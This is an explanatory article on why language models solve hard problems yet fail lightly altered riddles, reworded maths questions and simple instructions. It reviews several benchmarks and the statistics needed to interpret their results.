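# Why language models solve hard problems yet fail on reworded puzzles and simple instructions

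## What makes a model's failure "inhuman"?

The strongest large language models solve research-level mathematics. Yet language models also get easy questions wrong when someone changes a few words in a familiar puzzle, and they break simple instructions about length or format in otherwise good work. People often call such failures inhuman. The word covers several different claims, and experiments can check each of them.

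A riddle about a surgeon shows the pattern. *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), which compared models with human solvers, used the original in its prompts. A father and son are in a traffic accident, the father dies, and the surgeon who is to treat the boy cries out that he is the surgeon's own son. The surgeon is the boy's mother, and the riddle works because many people picture a surgeon as a man. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, changed the riddle so that an "emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father" refuses to operate because the boy is his son. His version ends with the question of how this is possible, but there is nothing to explain, since the surgeon is the father.

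Models explain it anyway. In a conversation shared from Mistral AI's chat service, the model replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother and added that the riddle exposes gender bias. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried the same wording on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and got a different wrong answer, that the boy must have two fathers. "Mother" contradicts the text. It is a stored answer, one the model learned from training text for the original puzzle and gave even though it no longer fits. "Two fathers" is consistent with the text, but it adds a parent who is needed only in the original riddle, where the father is dead.

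Anthropic knew about the problem and had given its earlier model, Claude 3.7, a standing instruction to quote every premise of a classic puzzle before solving it, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Anthropic dropped that instruction for Claude 4. When Willison put it back, Sonnet 4 still did not recognize that there was no riddle until he had prodded it several times. All of this evidence comes from single trials, and Willison's date from May 2025. These trials show that the error occurs but give little indication of how often, or whether current models still make it.

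Language models also solve far harder problems. In a note that Willison (2026) quoted in March, the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He added that he would apparently have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

### Basic terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

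The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they train it further on sample dialogues, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, so that it behaves as a helpful assistant. According to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*, an overview for cancer specialists, pretraining raises the probability of sequences that are common in the training text, and post-training raises the probability of sequences that suit a conversation. A famous riddle is an unusual question for such a system because the web repeats it many times with the same answer.

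In thinking mode, a model writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. A model trained to work this way is called a reasoning model. Many current models can answer with thinking mode on or off, and their scores can differ quite a bit between the two, so it matters which setting an experiment used.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. Researchers use it to compare models with each other or with people. The result is usually a single percentage, which can hide a great deal.

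### Three tests

For *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is simply that Monday comes after Sunday. Nine models answered all 60 riddles, original and altered, ten times each with thinking mode off. A hundred adults from the university's participant pool answered six riddles each.

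Overall the models got 67.9% right and the people 65.8%. On that evidence the two groups look much alike. Split by version, they look like opposites:

| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Describing a difference of this sort requires the solver's error profile, which records which items it gets wrong and what kinds of wrong answers it gives. Three tests of whether a failure is "inhuman" follow from this idea. Each test compares models with people, so it needs data from both.

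Under the difficulty test, a model's failures are inhuman if it fails items that people find easy while passing items that people find hard. Failing easy items isn't enough, because a model that did worse than people on everything would also do that, as a weak student does. The model's order of difficulty must differ from people's. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved Knuth's problem, got 97.7% of the original riddles right but only 34.6% of the altered ones. Researchers call such unevenness across tasks jaggedness. The riddle scores were measured with thinking mode off, which may not be the model's best setting.

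Fascendini and colleagues left out the eight trials in which a participant already knew the riddle, but the models had plainly seen many of the riddles before. When given the first 40% of each riddle and asked for the rest, Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Part of the reversal in the table therefore comes from comparing people who were hearing a riddle for the first time with models that had read it often. Not knowing the originals also helped people on the altered versions, because they had no remembered answer to resist. A stricter comparison would use people who know the originals well.

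The wrong-answer test checks whether a model's errors are of a kind that people rarely make. It considers the kind of error rather than the number, since two solvers can fail the same items in different ways. In the riddle experiment, 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from inventive readings, which find a trick where a literal answer would do. People read the altered riddles inventively in only 11.6% of trials, compared with 49.7% for the models. This gap is more notable because both groups were given the same misleading cue. Many of the altered riddles still end with "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining.

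Whether an error counts as inhuman can depend on how specifically one describes it. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* uses medical questions that deliberately break the usual patterns of medical text. In one answer, o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, asserted that blood pressure can be measured on the forehead. It is hard to imagine a doctor saying this. But the questions exploit the Einstellung effect, the tendency to apply a familiar method where it no longer fits, which psychologists first described in people. The error is an ordinary human one if described as fixation on the familiar, but probably not if described as a false belief about foreheads, though only answers from doctors could confirm this.

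The change test compares two versions of a question. A model meets it when its answer changes because of something people would ignore, or stays the same despite a change people would notice at once. The clearest case is a change that helps one group and hurts the other. In the riddle experiment, removing the trick raised people's accuracy by 30 percentage points and lowered the models' by 34. All nine models got worse, but by very different amounts, even without thinking mode. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%, and it read the altered riddles inventively about 3% of the time.

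People can also miss a change to a familiar puzzle. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) includes an altered version of a puzzle about three ants on the corners of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and the chance is zero. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4. One reply explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", much as an editor would correct a slip. A person who knew the puzzle might do the same.

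Something similar has happened with the surgeon riddle. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was given a variant in which the surgeon can operate on the boy, and it answered that the surgeon is the boy's mother. A reader of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of the business professor Ethan Mollick, commented that they had at first taken "can" for a misprint of "can't", and found the model's mistake "almost human". One reader proves little, but this is a reason not to call the surgeon error inhuman before a good number of people have been given the altered riddle, which is not among the 30 pairs in the Princeton experiment.

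A failure can meet one of these tests and not another. Suppose a model writes a good summary that runs 30 words over its limit. This may be inhuman by the difficulty test, because any adult can count words and few can solve Knuth's problem, but not by the wrong-answer test, because people often overrun word limits. The forehead claim looks like a wrong answer that people would not give, but with only one version of the question, we can't judge the effect of changing it.

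Some failures may meet none of the tests. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the research, divides models' cognitive failures into two groups. In the first, the model lacks an ability that people have, such as suppressing a habitual response when the context calls for a different one. In the second, it reproduces a human bias. The survey puts framing effects in the second group. Like people, models can respond differently to logically equivalent prompts that are phrased differently. A model that changes its answer when the wording changes is unreliable, but its failure is inhuman only if people give the same answer to both wordings.

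### Four situations

Researchers have looked for these failures in four situations. Discussions often run them together, although what counts as a correct response differs in each.

| Situation | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Altered puzzle | A well-known puzzle with a small edit that changes the correct answer, often making it obvious | A man must measure out four litres of water to escape, and one of his jugs already holds exactly four. |
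| Meaning-preserving rewording | A change of wording, names, order or format that leaves the correct answer as it was | A sum about Maria's twelve apples becomes a sum about Kenji's twelve apples. |
| Unstated condition | A fact that the question leaves out but the right answer depends on | Someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, and the car has to be there to be washed. |
| Instruction constraint | An explicit requirement on the output, such as a word limit, a format or a forbidden word | The prompt asks for a summary of at most 100 words. |

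The jug puzzle comes from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who give a typical wrong answer to it: one pour, where the man needs none.

Altering a puzzle, as with the jugs, changes the correct answer, while a meaning-preserving rewording, as with the apples, leaves it the same. A model that ignored every small edit would score perfectly on rewordings and fail every altered puzzle. A model that treated every edit as important would tend to do the reverse. So neither kind of experiment can show by itself that a model responds to what a question means, and good results on one are no reason to expect good results on the other.

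A question can be hard because it leaves a condition unstated, even if it isn't an edited version of a famous puzzle. Everyday questions leave out nearly all the background, because the person asking expects the listener to know how cars, shops and kitchens work. So an experimenter must decide which missing facts a reasonable person would fill in. Unlike the sum about the apples, that judgment about people is open to dispute.

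A model can do a task well and still fail by breaking a constraint in the instructions. For example, a summary may be accurate and well organised but, at 130 words, exceed its word limit. Researchers can mark such an answer separately for quality and for compliance with the limit, and a benchmark that records only quality will miss the failure.

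## What do models do when a famous puzzle is changed?

In the classic river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to get a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. His boat holds him and only one of them, and he can't leave the wolf alone with the goat, or the goat alone with the cabbage. He needs seven crossings. In 2024, people on the social network X began giving language models much easier versions. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes a version with a farmer, two chickens and a boat that holds one person and two animals. One crossing is enough, but models sometimes proposed five. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-4o was told that the farmer didn't need to cross at all, and it planned nine crossings.

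The statistician Colin Fraser collected many failures of this kind in 2024 by slightly changing familiar problems, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say his method inspired their benchmark. Posts like his can't show how often models fail, because people tend to share the funniest answers and ignore the correct ones.

*Understanding Logical Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024), a preprint without peer review, tested which changes matter in Cheryl's Birthday, a logic puzzle that went viral in 2015. Cheryl gives two friends ten possible dates, tells one the month and the other the day, and the friends work out the date from each other's remarks. GPT-4 solved the original every time and did well when the names, months or days were changed. When the pattern of the dates was changed so that the same method of elimination led to a different answer, it failed all three attempts at each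 of the ten variants. It often gave a date that wasn't among the ten options but was, according to the preprint, the answer to the original. That is hard to explain as anything other than a stored answer. On a less famous version of the puzzle, GPT-4 scored 33.3% after the pattern was changed. Ten variants are few, however, and the two sets may not have been equally hard.

Also in 2024, Sean Williams and James Huckle published a benchmark of 30 easy problems that models got wrong, 12 of them logic puzzles. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, cite it as a forerunner of their much larger collection, Unpuzzles.

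### How far accuracy falls

Unpuzzles pairs each of 97 well-known puzzles with a version that a person edited lightly to make the answer obvious. In one original, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one, depending on its current state, and so on. Ten lockers end up open. In the altered puzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. One of Google's Gemini models answered ten to both puzzles.

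Ten models answered both sets, and four people marked the answers.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4% | 38.1% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9% | 27.8% | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 34.0% | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 48.5% | 28.8 |
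| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 27.8 |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 26.9 |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |

In their text, Malek and colleagues say the drops range from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which doesn't match these scores. On either set of figures, every model did worse on the easy version. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the originals, solving 91, but it solved only 61 of the altered puzzles. The four reasoning models (o1, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) held up better than the rest, none of which solved even half of the altered puzzles.

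The editors had instructions to check that large models still gave the original answer or reused the original solution, and to try a different edit if they didn't. Some model had therefore already failed on each altered puzzle, so these percentages don't measure how often a random edit to a famous puzzle would mislead a model.

For eight of the ten models, the markers also looked for material that belonged to the original puzzle, such as an assumption or a step of its solution. They found some in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 answers to altered puzzles, 76 of GPT-4o's, 38 of o1's and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Comparing these counts with the accuracy scores suggests that about three-quarters to nine-tenths of each model's wrong answers contained such material. The worst cases, including 22 of o1's answers, reproduced the original solution almost entirely. One altered puzzle places two ducks in front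 of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, and asks how many ducks there are. The correct answer is five, but o1 treated "the chicken" as one duck's nickname and answered three, which is the answer to the original puzzle, where all the birds are ducks.

Some marked errors are less clear. In another altered puzzle, a man in the dark wants one sock for each foot from a drawer with socks in three colours. The expected answer is two. o1 answered four because it interpreted the puzzle as requiring a matching pair, as many people would.

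PHANTOM RECALL, the benchmark of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, has fewer puzzles but several versions of each, with 149 variants of 25 classics. They report near-perfect accuracy on the originals. On the variants, the six commercial models scored as follows:

| Model | Variants solved, of 149 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
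| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, solved 74, which is more than three of the six. Sheer size evidently gives little protection here.

In one variant, a condemned man must choose one of three rooms. The first has a raging fire, the second has trained shooters with loaded guns, and the third has lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the usual version, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. One model's answer to the variant was still the third room, on the grounds that after three days the lions would be dead or too weak to hurt him.

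Strict marking in PHANTOM RECALL probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge and without getting its fur wet. The expected answer is that the dog is bald. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues accept that a frozen river is also plausible, but their markers counted only the expected answer as correct. The researchers did rewrite 43 of the more open-ended variants to allow fewer answers.

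They also write that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants. However, the accuracy figures they label as human come from three people marking the models' answers, not from people solving the puzzles, so these figures can't support the comparison.

### A puzzle about chameleons

One pair from Unpuzzles shows how an old solution can interfere with solving a changed puzzle. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

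Suppose a purple chameleon meets a yellow one. The purple and yellow counts each fall by 1, and the maroon count rises by 2. The difference between purple and yellow stays the same, while the differences between maroon and the other two each change by 3. The same reasoning applies to any other meeting. So when we divide the difference between any two counts by 3, the remainder never changes.

For the whole island to be one colour, the other two counts must both be zero. Their difference is then zero, which is a multiple of 3, so it must have been a multiple of 3 from the start. But 13, 15 and 17 differ by 2, 2 and 4, none of which is a multiple of 3, so the answer is no.

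The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The purple and yellow ones can pair off, so all 47 are maroon after fifteen meetings. This solution doesn't require reasoning about remainders.

Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through the remainders anyway and answered no. It correctly found that the new counts leave remainders of 0, 0 and 2, but then said that 47 maroon chameleons would leave a remainder of 1, which didn't fit the starting position. The correct remainder is 2, which does fit. Without that error, its method would not have led to the old answer.

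o1 also used remainders, but did the arithmetic correctly and answered yes. Its argument was still incomplete. It showed that remainders don't rule out an all-maroon island, which is not the same as showing how the chameleons could get there. Malek and colleagues count this as a correct answer that carries traces of the original, and accuracy scores alone would miss it.

### Inability or recall?

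A model might fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve the easy problem, or because the familiar text leads it to the old solution. To tell these apart, Malek and colleagues retold 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleon puzzle became one about football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third, so after 31 meetings between Spurs and Arsenal fans, everyone supports Chelsea. A model that can't solve this kind of problem should fail both versions, so if it fails only the chameleon version, it has the ability and something about the familiar text must be causing the failure.

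| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better on the retold versions, by 5 to 19 points, so inability doesn't explain all of their failures on the altered puzzles. But GPT-4o still got about half of the retold questions wrong, and o1 about two-fifths, although the answers are meant to be just as obvious. The models may have recognised some of the old puzzles in their new setting, or they may have been unable to solve the retold questions.

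The method used to make the retold versions also favours them. The researchers had o1 and a Gemini Flash model write the new text, then put each question back to the model that had written it and started again if it answered wrongly. This widens the gap between scores on the altered and retold puzzles, because the altered ones were kept only if models failed them and the retold ones only if a model solved them. GPT-4o gained the most despite taking no part in the retelling, so these checks probably don't explain the whole effect, but a retelling that one model can solve may be easier for all of them.

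o3 shows no drop at all on these 64 puzzles, with 73% on the originals and 75% on the altered versions. That seems to contradict its 13-point drop on the full set, and the figures don't fit together. On the full set, o3 got only 12 of the 97 originals wrong. On the 64 it got about 17 wrong, and a part can't contain more errors than the whole. The questions, the runs or the marking must have differed. If o3 had made at most 12 errors on the 64 originals, it would have scored at least 81%, and a drop of about six points would have appeared. The result is still good for o3, but it isn't firm evidence that the model was immune.

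### Noticing a change and overriding it

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models often notice a small edit to a problem but go wrong later. Their dataset has 80 altered puzzles, built on ten basic ideas, and 84 altered maths problems. One puzzle adapts Fibonacci's question about how a pair of rabbits multiplies, but describes the pair as "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary, and went back to the Fibonacci sequence. Another prompt stated that "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem", referring to a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, but the model treated the sentence as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

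To measure this, Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of a model's reasoning and judge whether they reflected the conditions of the altered question. They then calculated accuracy among only the answers that passed. They ran Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both with and without thinking mode, which allows a comparison within a single model. These are its results on the puzzles:

| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning reflects the conditions | Accuracy among those answers | Accuracy overall |
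|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking mode off | 84.2% | 74.3% | 67.7% |
| Thinking mode on | 96.3% | 38.3% | 37.2% |

In thinking mode, the model identified the conditions more often, but its accuracy fell by 30 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored lower with thinking mode on (52.8%) than off (73.3%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 66% either way. Reasoning models scored higher on Unpuzzles and PHANTOM RECALL, but those results compare separate models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in much more than thinking mode.

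Jang and colleagues also measured what share of the paragraphs in a model's reasoning were closer to the solution of the original problem than to the solution of the altered one. Accuracy changed little as this share rose to about 40%, then fell sharply. In wrong answers, the share grew as the reasoning went on, which is consistent with the model starting on the altered problem and then drifting towards the familiar original.

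The judge's test is fairly loose, however. The reasoning only has to resemble some part of the reference solution, so a model could pass without fully taking in the changed condition. A more basic problem with the maths half is that some of its reference answers are wrong. One question asks for every real number *x* that satisfies (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2. The reference answer is 3 or −1, but at −1 the denominator is zero, so only 3 works. Another uses each of the numbers 1 to 9 once, with *a* to *f* being consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (*abc* − *def*)/*ghi*. The reference answer is 1/36, but (2×3×5 − 1×4×6)/(7×8×9) is 1/84, which is smaller. These are two of only six maths problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples. A model that solved either one correctly would be marked wrong, so the puzzle results deserve more trust than the maths results.

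### Newer models

The models in all three datasets date from May 2025 or earlier. Several generations have followed, and the scores above may not apply to them. In the 2026 riddle experiment by Fascendini and colleagues, the nine models tested also did much worse on average on altered riddles than on the originals.

Later tests give only indirect evidence. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on human-written puzzles. Only three of the 75 riddles used to compare all the models were solved by none of them. However, these riddles weren't altered, and models could already solve most original puzzles in 2025. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), a personal project from May, included modified riddles among its 94 short prompts. It reports that a "handful" of prompts still gave differing results across the six GPT and Claude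 runs, but it mixes the riddles with several other kinds of trap, so it doesn't isolate performance on altered puzzles.

The Unpuzzles data are public, so the test would be easy to rerun, but newer models may have trained on that data. A high score would therefore be hard to interpret unless the researchers also wrote new edits of puzzles.

### Is the model correcting a typo?

When a model gives the usual answer to a changed puzzle, it may be making a sensible guess about what the asker meant, even though it seems to have misread the question. Someone who types out nearly all of a famous puzzle probably means the famous puzzle. A single different word may well be a slip, and a helpful reader would answer the intended question.

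A calculation with made-up numbers shows that the objection is a serious one. Imagine 10,000 people who send a model something close to a famous puzzle. Suppose 99% of them mean the original, and 1% of those garble it into exactly the altered text. That makes 99 people. The remaining 100 people mean the altered version and type it correctly. The model therefore receives the altered text from 199 people, of whom 100 mean what it says. As a formula:

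P(literal meaning | altered text) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

So even when the text is clear, the literal reading is only about 50% likely. That figure depends heavily on how easily a slip could produce that exact text. If only one person in 1,000 would garble the original puzzle this way, the literal reading becomes about 91% likely. If the garbling rate stays at 1% but 10% of askers mean the altered version, it becomes about 92% likely. That 10% is plausible once trick questions for chatbots have become popular.

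The objection is therefore stronger for some edits than for others. Someone could easily type 15 chameleons instead of 13, but is much less likely to write by accident that a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, or that a problem is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. When a typo and a deliberate change are about equally likely, it makes sense to mention both readings.

Some models do write that they are reinterpreting the question, as with the ants in PHANTOM RECALL and the Tower of Hanoi sentence. Other answers don't fit the objection, because they are wrong for both versions of the puzzle. In one pair from Unpuzzles, four people with supplies, weighing 290 kg in all, want to cross a river. Their boat carries 100 kg in the original and 300 kg in the altered version. Given the altered version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the weights and wrote that the total was within the limit. It then wrote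 that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg", and planned five crossings. One crossing carries 170 kg, so the plan wouldn't work for the original 100 kg boat.

Gemini 1.5 Pro made a similar mistake on a puzzle about taking socks from a drawer. In the original, the socks come in three colours, so four socks guarantee a matching pair. In the altered version all the socks are green, so two are enough, but the model answered eleven. That is wrong for both versions, so the model wasn't giving the original puzzle's answer on the assumption that the user had meant to ask it.

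Models do better when the chameleons become football fans, which is the clearest evidence that inability isn't the cause of their failures. But it doesn't show whether they fail because they recall the old solution or because they take the new text for a misprint of the old puzzle. Both explanations predict the improvement, since the football version is less likely to trigger either mistake. Comparing puzzles by fame doesn't help either, because a less famous puzzle is less likely to be in the model's memory and also less likely to be what the asker had in mind.

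A better experiment would use one puzzle and vary how much the change looks like a typo. A model that corrects typos should override a one-digit change more often than an added sentence that rules out the old solution. It should also override changes more often when the rest of the prompt is full of spelling mistakes. If the model is recalling the old solution instead, neither the type of change nor the spelling mistakes should matter much, as long as the puzzle stays equally recognisable.

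The most direct way to test whether a model is correcting presumed typos is to tell it that the wording is exact. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, using three versions of a hint that the problem contained no typographical errors and that the model must follow the instructions given. Accuracy on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, depending on the hint, and accuracy on a second set of altered maths problems rose from 30.6% to between 32.0% and 40.5%. Presumed typos may therefore explain some of the errors, though the margins of uncertainty are wide and a hint may also help just by making the model read more carefully. Most of the errors remained, and typo correction can't easily explain those, though some may come from mistakes in the answer key.

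That test covered one model and only maths problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran a similar test on puzzles, using a longer prompt. They told five small open models not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the text didn't state. Accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points, but the best model still got only 56.4% of the variants right. They also told the models to read the problem twice and check their answers, so we can't attribute the gain to any one instruction. A cleaner test would give current models both the original and altered puzzles, each with a single added sentence saying that the wording is deliberate.

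## Do correct answers survive when only the wording changes?

Rewording a question without changing its meaning leaves the correct answer the same, so it should be an easier test than altering a puzzle. Yet some of the best-known reports of brittle reasoning come from rewording experiments. Their results are hard to interpret because a model can give different answers to identical text, and a supposed rewording sometimes changes more than the wording.

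### New names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started from GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems. Because models may have seen those problems in training, the researchers turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. This changes more than the wording, since new numbers give a new answer, but the steps of the solution stay the same, and a pupil who can solve one version should be able to solve the others.

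Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored between about 69% and 81% across the 50 versions of the question set, and GPT-4o scored between about 91% and 98%. Most models also did worse on the new questions than on the 100 originals. The researchers concluded that language models "are not performing formal reasoning".

The variation between sets is no more than chance would produce, according to *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a critique written that November for the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. If a model gets each question right with probability *p*, its score on *N* questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). For GPT-4o, with *p* at 0.95 and *N* at 100, that is 2.2 percentage points, so most sets should give scores between about 91% and 99%. For Llama 3 8B, with *p* at 0.74, most scores should fall between about 65% and 83%. The observed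 ranges for both models are no wider than these.

The drop in the average is stronger evidence, but the new questions also have bigger numbers. One original problem involves 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. Its template draws the total from between 100 and 500 and the bouncy balls from between 85 and 200, so it can't generate the original. An ICLR blog post measured how often two small models make addition mistakes and estimated how much the larger numbers would lower their accuracy on this template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 4.5 points, close to its actual drop of 5.9 points on the whole set. For Llama 3 8B, it was less than one point.

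Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found the same shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. They re-ran 20 of the original models, all with publicly downloadable weights. The 50 versions of each template tend to be similarly hard, so their analysis gave each template its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models then showed a statistically significant change, and four of those changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

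The other 12 models may also have had a drop. With only 100 original questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of four points, so the experiment could easily miss a drop of a few points. But drops this small and uncertain are weak grounds for a general conclusion about whether language models reason.

Newer models can show only a small drop in accuracy. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, Kutakh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model chosen for its low cost, on 1,000 pairs of original and new questions. The model got 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions right.

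### Counting flips

Accuracy can stay the same even when the results on many individual questions change. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. After a rewording, 50 questions go from right to wrong and another 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 90%, but the model's result has changed on 100 questions, a flip rate of 10%.

A flip rate means little, however, without knowing how often the model flips when the wording stays the same. Most models choose their words partly at random, so two runs of identical text can give different answers. If a model has a 0.9 chance of getting each question right, the chance that it is right on one run and wrong on the other is

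2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

This model would flip on 18% of the questions even without rewording, so a 10% flip rate after rewording would not show that it is sensitive to wording. A second model might always get the same 900 questions right and the other 100 wrong in their original wording. It also scores 90%, but it never flips on identical text, so if 10% of its answers flipped after rewording, the wording must have caused all 100 flips. Because the two models have the same accuracy, telling them apart requires running the identical questions more than once.

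An experiment should report both accuracy and the flip rate, because each can largely miss a change that the other detects. Let *p* be the chance of a right answer to a question under the first wording and *q* the chance under the second. The expected flip rate between the wordings exceeds the noise, which is the average flip rate between repeat runs of the same wording, by (*p* − *q*)². If a rewording lowers the chance from 0.9 to 0.8 on every question, accuracy falls by ten points, but the flip rate is only one point above the noise. If it takes half the questions from certainly right to certainly wrong and does the reverse to the other half, accuracy doesn't change, but every question flips.

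Many experimenters switch off the randomness by making the model always choose its most likely next token. Repeat runs then come out almost identical, but a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability can still switch between them after a trivial change in the text. It is better to leave the randomness on, run each wording many times, and compare how often the model is right.

In Kutakh's count, 18 of the 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, a flip rate of 2.3%. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 100 experiments. But the evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests, because the 1,000 pairs come from only 100 templates and several of the 18 may be versions of one problem. The comparison also can't separate the effect of new names from that of larger numbers.

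### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, avoided most of these problems by asking a very simple question many times. They made the question, known as the "Alice in Wonderland" problem, public in May 2024. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Neither N nor M is ever more than seven, so the arithmetic can't be the difficulty.

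GPT-4 answered each of four versions of the same problem 60 times. It was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another, although only the numbers differed. With 60 runs, chance rarely moves a score by more than about 13 points either way, so it can't explain the gap. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o got 59% right, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models from that period stayed below 40%, and some never answered correctly.

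The researchers also kept the same opening but asked simpler questions, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer as the original and requires the model to count Alice as a girl. Models that had failed the original did well on these controls, and the large swings between versions mostly disappeared. The models could therefore handle the family terms and the addition, but they didn't reliably combine them from the brother's point of view.

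Once the problem was public, high scores on it became harder to interpret because a model might have seen it in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved nearly every version, but its score dropped sharply on a similar problem involving both Alice and Bob, which the researchers hadn't yet published. To test whether training on the original problem could produce this pattern, they trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of it. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original but stayed poor on the Alice and Bob problem. Exposure in training could therefore explain Claude's results, though this experiment doesn't confirm that it does.

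Reasoning models did better on average, but their scores still swung between versions. The table compares their scores on a variant about friends instead of siblings with those on the 2024 AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

The last row is the report's most extreme case so far of a model failing an easy task while passing a hard one. o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70% on the friends problem and two harder variants, though the researchers couldn't rule out that these models had trained on similar questions.

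Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems are all closely related and have only four to six versions each. Their results show that some models are extremely unstable on this type of question, but not how common such questions are. They also tested no models from 2026.

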